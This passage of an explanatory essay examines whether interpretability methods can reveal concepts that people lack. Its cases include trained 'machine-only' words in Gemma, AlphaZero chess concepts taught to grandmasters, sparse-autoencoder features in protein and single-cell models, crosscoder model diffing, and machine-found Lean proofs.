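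Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model than Gemma, wrote each long description from Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word. Gemini may sometimes have described the style of Gemma's answers rather than their content. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", because Gemma's answers about that word were full of "like".

Plug-in evaluation can also reward a bad definition. The description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, better than the word itself, but its recommendations included random strings of characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. These make an answer wrong, so the score is high, but someone who read the description would get a strange idea of what an ordinary wrong answer looks like. Like an NLA's reconstruction score, plug-in evaluation measures whether a text has the right effect on a model and can't show whether a person would learn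 the right thing from it.

### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early version of the experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers. One suggestion was "lack", which looked like a mistake but did make answers shorter. When they asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and added "Give me a lack answer", it listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and then wrote "Repeat." Across many questions, the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

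Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they have similar effects on models. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of the work, argues that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, since asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't make it nearly as terse. Odd phrasing alone doesn't explain the effect, because asking for a "record" answer in the later experiment didn't shorten Gemma's replies at all.

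This matters for NLAs, whose descriptions also pass from one model to another. If "lack" appeared in a description, the reconstructor might treat it as meaning brevity, and a model that paraphrased the text might preserve that meaning. The tests for a private code would then not detect the problem, but a person would think the description was about something missing. Nobody has shown that this happens in NLAs. To test for it, researchers could have people rewrite the descriptions as they understand them and check whether the reconstruction gets worse.

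### Whether using a word means understanding it

People already understand all seven properties in the table. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained a word for something much less familiar: answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to Gemma's usual answer. In the terms used earlier, people have a definition of this property, which anyone can follow, but lack an ability. Hardly anyone could look at two sensible recipes and judge which one Gemini would be more likely to write.

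The researchers trained this word, for "likely" answers, together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. When they asked Gemma for a "likely" answer, it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. The word seems partly to mean "short", since 63% of these answers also counted as short. But it means more than that, because when they asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, only 4% were short, while 24% were still likely, compared with 11% for the prompt with examples.

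A person who uses this word can get what she asks for without knowing what makes an answer likely. This control is useful, but it seems wrong to call it understanding, because the word's meaning is in an embedding that only Gemma can use. She would understand the word better if she could predict which of two new answers Gemini would prefer, or explain why a particular answer failed.

The word can still help her recover the concept, because she can use it to produce as many examples as she likes. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim did this on a small scale. They had an earlier Gemma model score its own answers, and trained a word for the ones it rated highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, the average score was 3.8 out of 5, and when they asked for the opposite, it was 3.2. Reading the answers showed them more than the scores did. The very good tiramisu recipe was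 effusive and used rich language, but when they asked for a very bad one, the model refused to give a recipe.

Brevity could mislead her about the word for likely answers, just as extra pieces misled the labeller of the chess feature. She would have to ask for likely answers that aren't short and work out what they have in common.

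## Concepts found in machines that people did not have

Learning a concept from examples alone is easier to test in chess than in language, because a player's move can be checked against the machine's. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the internals of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, for concepts that people lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first released as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, by showing them positions and the program's moves without naming or describing the concepts.

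AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations, or lines. It learned only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong matches between the network's activations and many human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for what remained, $M - H$, where $M$ is what the machine knows and $H$ is what people know.

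### From rejected moves to candidate concepts

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. The disagreements probably came from something AlphaZero learned late in training.

In each position, AlphaZero's search settles on one line and rejects others. The researchers assumed that some concept motivates the choice and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activation $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same point in a rejected line. They looked for the vector $v$ that solves

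$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T,$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Making this sum small drives most entries to zero, which is why the vector is called sparse. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the chosen line has to win by some margin.)

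Suppose an activation has three numbers. The chosen line's activations are (4, 2, 7) and then (5, 6, 7), and the rejected line's are (4, 1, 7) and then (6, 3, 8). Only the second number is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so $v = (0, 1, 0)$ separates the lines. If AlphaZero chose its line to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Finding such a vector proves very little. One of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers per position, far more than the number of comparisons, so some vector will nearly always fit. Many of the vectors they found applied to only one position or stood for concepts people already had, so they used two filters to remove these.

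The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. The researchers trained the student to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

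After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students played the test positions as well as versions of AlphaZero trained for 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students who studied one concept also got better at random positions, so the prototypes taught them something general too.

The second filter was meant to remove concepts that people already have. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and another 17,184 from human games through the network. They then counted how many independent directions the activations covered, a number known as the rank:

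| | AlphaZero's games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Raw positions | 728 | 730 |
| Layer 19 | 8,269 | 7,857 |
| Layer 23 | 6,771 | 6,544 |

The raw positions had almost the same rank, which suggests that AlphaZero's lead in the later layers doesn't come simply from more varied positions. For each concept vector $v$, the researchers then calculated how well they could rebuild it from $k$ basic directions $u_i^h$ of the human games and from $k$ basic directions $u_i^a$ of AlphaZero's games:

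$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2.$$

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

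A weakness of the novelty score is that it depends on which positions come up in human games, not on what the players think about them. When AlphaZero's network processes a human game, it applies all its own concepts, including any that neither player had. The score could therefore miss a concept that people lack if it applies to common positions, or mark a familiar concept as new if people rarely reach the positions it concerns. Better evidence of novelty is that top grandmasters missed most of the moves.

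### Teaching the grandmasters

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, which differed from player to player. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
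| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 52 (46%)** |

(The journal article gives the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points that it reports fits 7 of 16.)

If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, a change this large would occur by chance about one time in 40. But much of the change comes from the first player. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in six.

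The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight concepts up and two down, the standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than twice its error, but the result is less certain than the reported error implies.

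A bigger problem is the lack of a control. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) acknowledges that nobody tested the grandmasters on a concept they hadn't studied. They may have learned only that these puzzles tend to have slow, strange-looking answers. Schut doubts that this effect was large, since top players already work with chess programs all the time, and adds that such general learning would be valuable anyway. That is true, but it wouldn't show that anybody had learned a particular concept. The neural-network students did have a comparison group, and studying one concept improved their play in general, which makes the worry more serious. A fairer test would teach each grandmaster half of their concepts and then test them on the full set.

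The puzzles also differed between the two tests. The researchers assigned them at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each test, one set could easily be harder. Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero may have hidden some learning, because players in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. But a player can also find the right move for a reason unrelated to the concept.

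### What the players may have learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen, conventionally counted as nine points, for a bishop and a knight, counted as six together, and still stand better. The same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn hasn't moved.

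Another puzzle for this concept required a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn away from White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first test. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what these positions have in common. They describe the concept as improving one's pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses, but warn that this may not capture it. To clarify the meaning, they looked for human-labelled concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig* through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". The concept in the two puzzles was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But their map contains 29% of all possible links between concepts, so a single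 link doesn't narrow the meaning much.

If the teaching worked, the players probably learned a better rule for when to use concepts they already had. In the earlier notation, they acquired a new $g$ and not a new $c$. They needed more than a fact, because knowing AlphaZero's move in one puzzle doesn't solve the next, and more than a word, since nobody had a definition to give them. A missing distinction is closer, but the players could see every piece on the board, whereas someone without the right cone cells can't see red. They also knew all the elements, including provoking a pawn, gaining space and sacrificing a queen. A new rule would fit the researchers' observation that AlphaZero seems to give less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

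The gap may also come partly from a missing ability. One concept involved giving up a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before being taught the concept, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because the opponent could reply with a rook. AlphaZero had calculated further and found that the rook would be badly placed.

Better tests could separate these possibilities. Researchers could ask the players to sort new positions by whether the concept applies, with too little time to calculate. They could also ask a player who had improved to teach the concept to another grandmaster. If the second player improved too, people would be able to pass on the concept without AlphaZero.

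### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

A study of another chess network seems to support Olah's conjecture about alien abstractions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but their accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations.

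A probe for a human concept can show that the concept is hard to find in a layer, but not that an unfamiliar concept has replaced it. A chess network that has to output a move may simply discard the information that a knight has an outpost once it has used it.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in random order. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They attribute the drop to the network's reliance on memorised patterns, but the probes were trained on ordinary chess positions and may have failed to transfer. Training new probes on Chess960 didn't help, but 240 positions for six concepts were probably too few. The AlphaZero study is stronger evidence of unfamiliar concepts because it looked for them directly and then tried to use them.

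### Protein features that no database lists

In biology, a feature without a label may be a discovery. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in about 20 common kinds. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, without any description of what the protein does. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small model called ESM-2 and compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label the parts of proteins.

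Up to 2,548 features per layer matched known biological concepts, while at most 46 of the model's neurons did. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, they found features for single amino acids but none for the biological concepts. This control is useful because features of random networks can easily get convincing labels.

More than 80% of the features had no match in Swiss-Prot. Among the matched features, some apparent errors were cases where Swiss-Prot lacked a label. One feature was active on a particular amino acid in the Nudix motif, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active on one protein that Swiss-Prot didn't list as having the motif, but another database, InterPro, did. Another feature similarly picked out a protein with a missing label for a region called peptidase S1.

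These are real successes, confirmed by a second database. But biologists already had the concept of a Nudix motif. Swiss-Prot was only missing a fact about one protein, which somebody had already recorded elsewhere. A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. That might be new to everybody, but Simon and Zou say it still needs testing. Even if it's right, it would be another missing fact rather than a new concept.

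Some features made finer distinctions than the database did. One was active on only two positions in a region hundreds of amino acids long, and it identified that region in all 45 of the relevant test proteins. At most, biologists lack a word for those two positions, since they can locate and study them. Simon and Zou also steered the model with features that respond to a pattern in which the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position. Strengthening these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three places later. This shows that the model uses the pattern, which biologists already know from collagen.

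Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe features that Swiss-Prot's labels didn't cover, using example proteins and database information about them. Its descriptions predicted the features' activity on new proteins fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.72. But a description written from existing database entries is likely to use existing ideas. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) extends this approach to a larger model, ESMC, and reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 of its features and sorted them into 14 categories.

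A stricter labeling rule left most features without a label. *RumiFold* (2026) also describes autoencoders with 16,384 features, trained on a language model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A feature received a label only if it predicted a known concept on new proteins better than an untrained set of features did. Of the trained features, 13.7% passed, against 1.1% for the untrained set. The two papers study different models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, if a describer gives every feature a description, having a description is no evidence that people have the concept.

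The other 86.3% aren't all discoveries either. Some may be noise or combinations of known properties. Under the stricter rule, a concept also counts as absent if its database entry is missing. A feature that correctly finds something missing from the database therefore gets a lower score, even though such features are the ones a biologist would most like to see.

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They traced much of its success to the lengths of the fragments, and a simpler test based on those lengths also worked on a separate group of patients. The link to Alzheimer's was new, but fragment length was already a familiar concept, so doctors can measure it without the model and try to find out why it matters. This makes the finding much easier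 to use than AlphaZero's concepts, but a weaker test of whether people can learn a concept they lack.

### Models that predict without an explanation

An interpreter may also look for a concept that the model never learned. Biologists would like to use Geneformer and scGPT, models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, to learn which genes control which others. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found many features in these models that correspond to known biological processes. But when it tested 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, it found little sign that the features reflected which genes each one is known to control.

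A likely reason is that genes can become active together without controlling each other. If gene A switches on both B and C, then B predicts C well, even though changing B wouldn't affect C. A model can therefore predict well by learning which genes are active together. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites two studies of single-cell models that are consistent with this. One found such correlations, but not the causal pathways, in the models' attention patterns. In the other, the models were no better than simpler methods at predicting what happens when an experimenter alters a gene.

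Between 41% and 55% of the features in the single-cell study had no label in the biological databases, and it is still unclear whether these are noise or unknown biology. At least 95% of them tended to be active together with labelled features. This is weak evidence that they mean something, because nearly all the features fell into only 6 to 12 groups, so almost any feature would share a group with a labelled one. The study acknowledges this and notes that nobody had tested the unlabelled features by intervening on them.

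Planetary orbits are a cleaner case, because everyone knows the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. Isaac Newton explained such orbits by a force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The researchers trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet, then searched for a simple formula that matched its answers. If the network had been using Newton's law, the search should have found it. Instead, the search found formulas that had no physical meaning and differed between samples of solar systems. The network seems to have predicted orbits using a collection of shortcuts. Ancient astronomers similarly predicted the planets' positions quite well using combinations of circles,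 without a concept of gravity.

Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability explains the model and not the world, and that training has to encourage models to learn mechanisms. The first claim is right, and it applies even when interpretability succeeds. A protein feature is a hypothesis about proteins until a biologist checks it against something other than the model. The second claim seems too strong as a general rule, since ESM-2 learned many real biological concepts just by predicting amino acids. It's hard to know beforehand which models will resemble ESM-2 and which the orbit network. A researcher who finds no new concept in a model therefore can't tell, without further tests, whether the method missed it or the model never had it.

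### Finding features that only one model has

AlphaZero's researchers used human games to decide which concepts were new. A more direct approach is to compare two networks. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder that handles two models at once. Both models read the same text. The crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths $f_j$ and uses it to rebuild the activations of both models:

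$$h^A \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A, \qquad h^B \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B.$$

Feature $j$ thus has a direction $d_j^A$ in model A and another, $d_j^B$, in model B. If a feature exists only in B, then $d_j^A$ should be close to zero. Researchers therefore calculate

$$\rho_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert},$$

which is about 0.5 for a shared feature, near 1 for a feature that only B has, and near 0 for one that only A has. Nobody has to know what the feature means to calculate this, so in principle the method could find concepts that no one has thought of.

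The obvious use is to compare a language model before and after its developers train it to be a chat assistant. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B and found that many features that seemed to exist only in the chat model were false positives. There were two causes. The usual training method adds a penalty of

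$$f_j\big(\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert\big)$$

for each active feature. If a feature helps only slightly in rebuilding A's activations, the crosscoder can reduce the total penalty by shrinking $d_j^A$ to zero, although A does have the feature. A may also represent the same concept through a combination of other features, in which case the crosscoder counts it once as a shared concept and again as a new one.

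Minder, Dumas and colleagues checked each suspect feature by measuring how much its direction could still explain in the original model. They also trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features without penalising the lengths of their directions, which produced fewer false positives. The remaining features included ones for false information, personal questions to the assistant, and several reasons to refuse a request. The developers had presumably trained the model to handle such cases, and all of these features have descriptions people can understand.

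In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers. They reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model, so that it didn't have to represent every feature as shared. They found a feature related to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. An auditor could use this method to discover a bias without suspecting it first, which is an advantage over a probe.

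But a concept that one model has and another lacks is usually one that people have. To find concepts that people lack, researchers would need one of the two models to stand in for people. In chess, a good candidate is Maia, a network trained to predict human moves. Researchers could look for features that AlphaZero has and Maia lacks. This would be better than comparing games, because Maia wouldn't automatically apply AlphaZero's concepts to human positions. It would still produce false positives, since Maia may lack concepts that strong players have. A stand-in is harder to find for language models, because a model trained on human writing may already have learned patterns in it that no human reader has noticed.

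### Proofs in a language that people share

Machines can also write out new knowledge, so nobody needs to read it from their activations. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other famous conjectures. OpenAI published the proof, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A computer can check each small step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, so mathematicians can accept the result without trusting the model.

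The statement that the models proved was already in mathematicians' own terms, so people had lacked a fact rather than a concept. Lean also limits how foreign the proof can be. A proof may introduce new concepts, but each must be defined using earlier ones, and the chain of definitions ends in concepts that Lean's users already accept. Every new concept $D$ therefore comes with its rule $D = g(c_1,\dots,c_n)$. Mathematicians may have no word for $D$, and the rule may be too long to keep in mind, but they can't be missing the distinction. AlphaZero's concept vectors come with no such chain of definitions. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same contrast in general terms in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*. They argue that people can inspect, correct and pass on explicit knowledge, such as a rule or an equation, but can't do so directly with knowledge that exists only in a model's parameters.

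Many mathematicians don't think a checked proof is enough. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal. They also said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

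A person can use Lean to confirm that every step of a proof follows from the ones before it and still have no idea why the proof works. Someone who understands the proof can say which assumption matters most, predict what would go wrong without it, and use the main idea on a different problem. A mathematician who could do none of this would have learned little from the proof except that the conjecture is true.

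The AlphaZero study has nearly the opposite strengths. Its final test measured whether the players could use an idea in new positions, which understanding should make possible. But nobody could write the idea down, so nobody could check that the players had learned what AlphaZero used. Researchers could combine the two approaches by having mathematicians study a machine's proof and then try related problems, and comparing their results with those of a group that had studied a different proof.

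The proof may also leave out some of what the model has learned. Lean records the steps that worked, but not what led the model to try them. If the model has learned to recognize promising approaches, that knowledge is in its activations and not in the proof, and mathematicians might value it more than the theorem. Researchers could look for it by comparing the steps the model chose with those it rejected, as Schut and colleagues did with chess moves.
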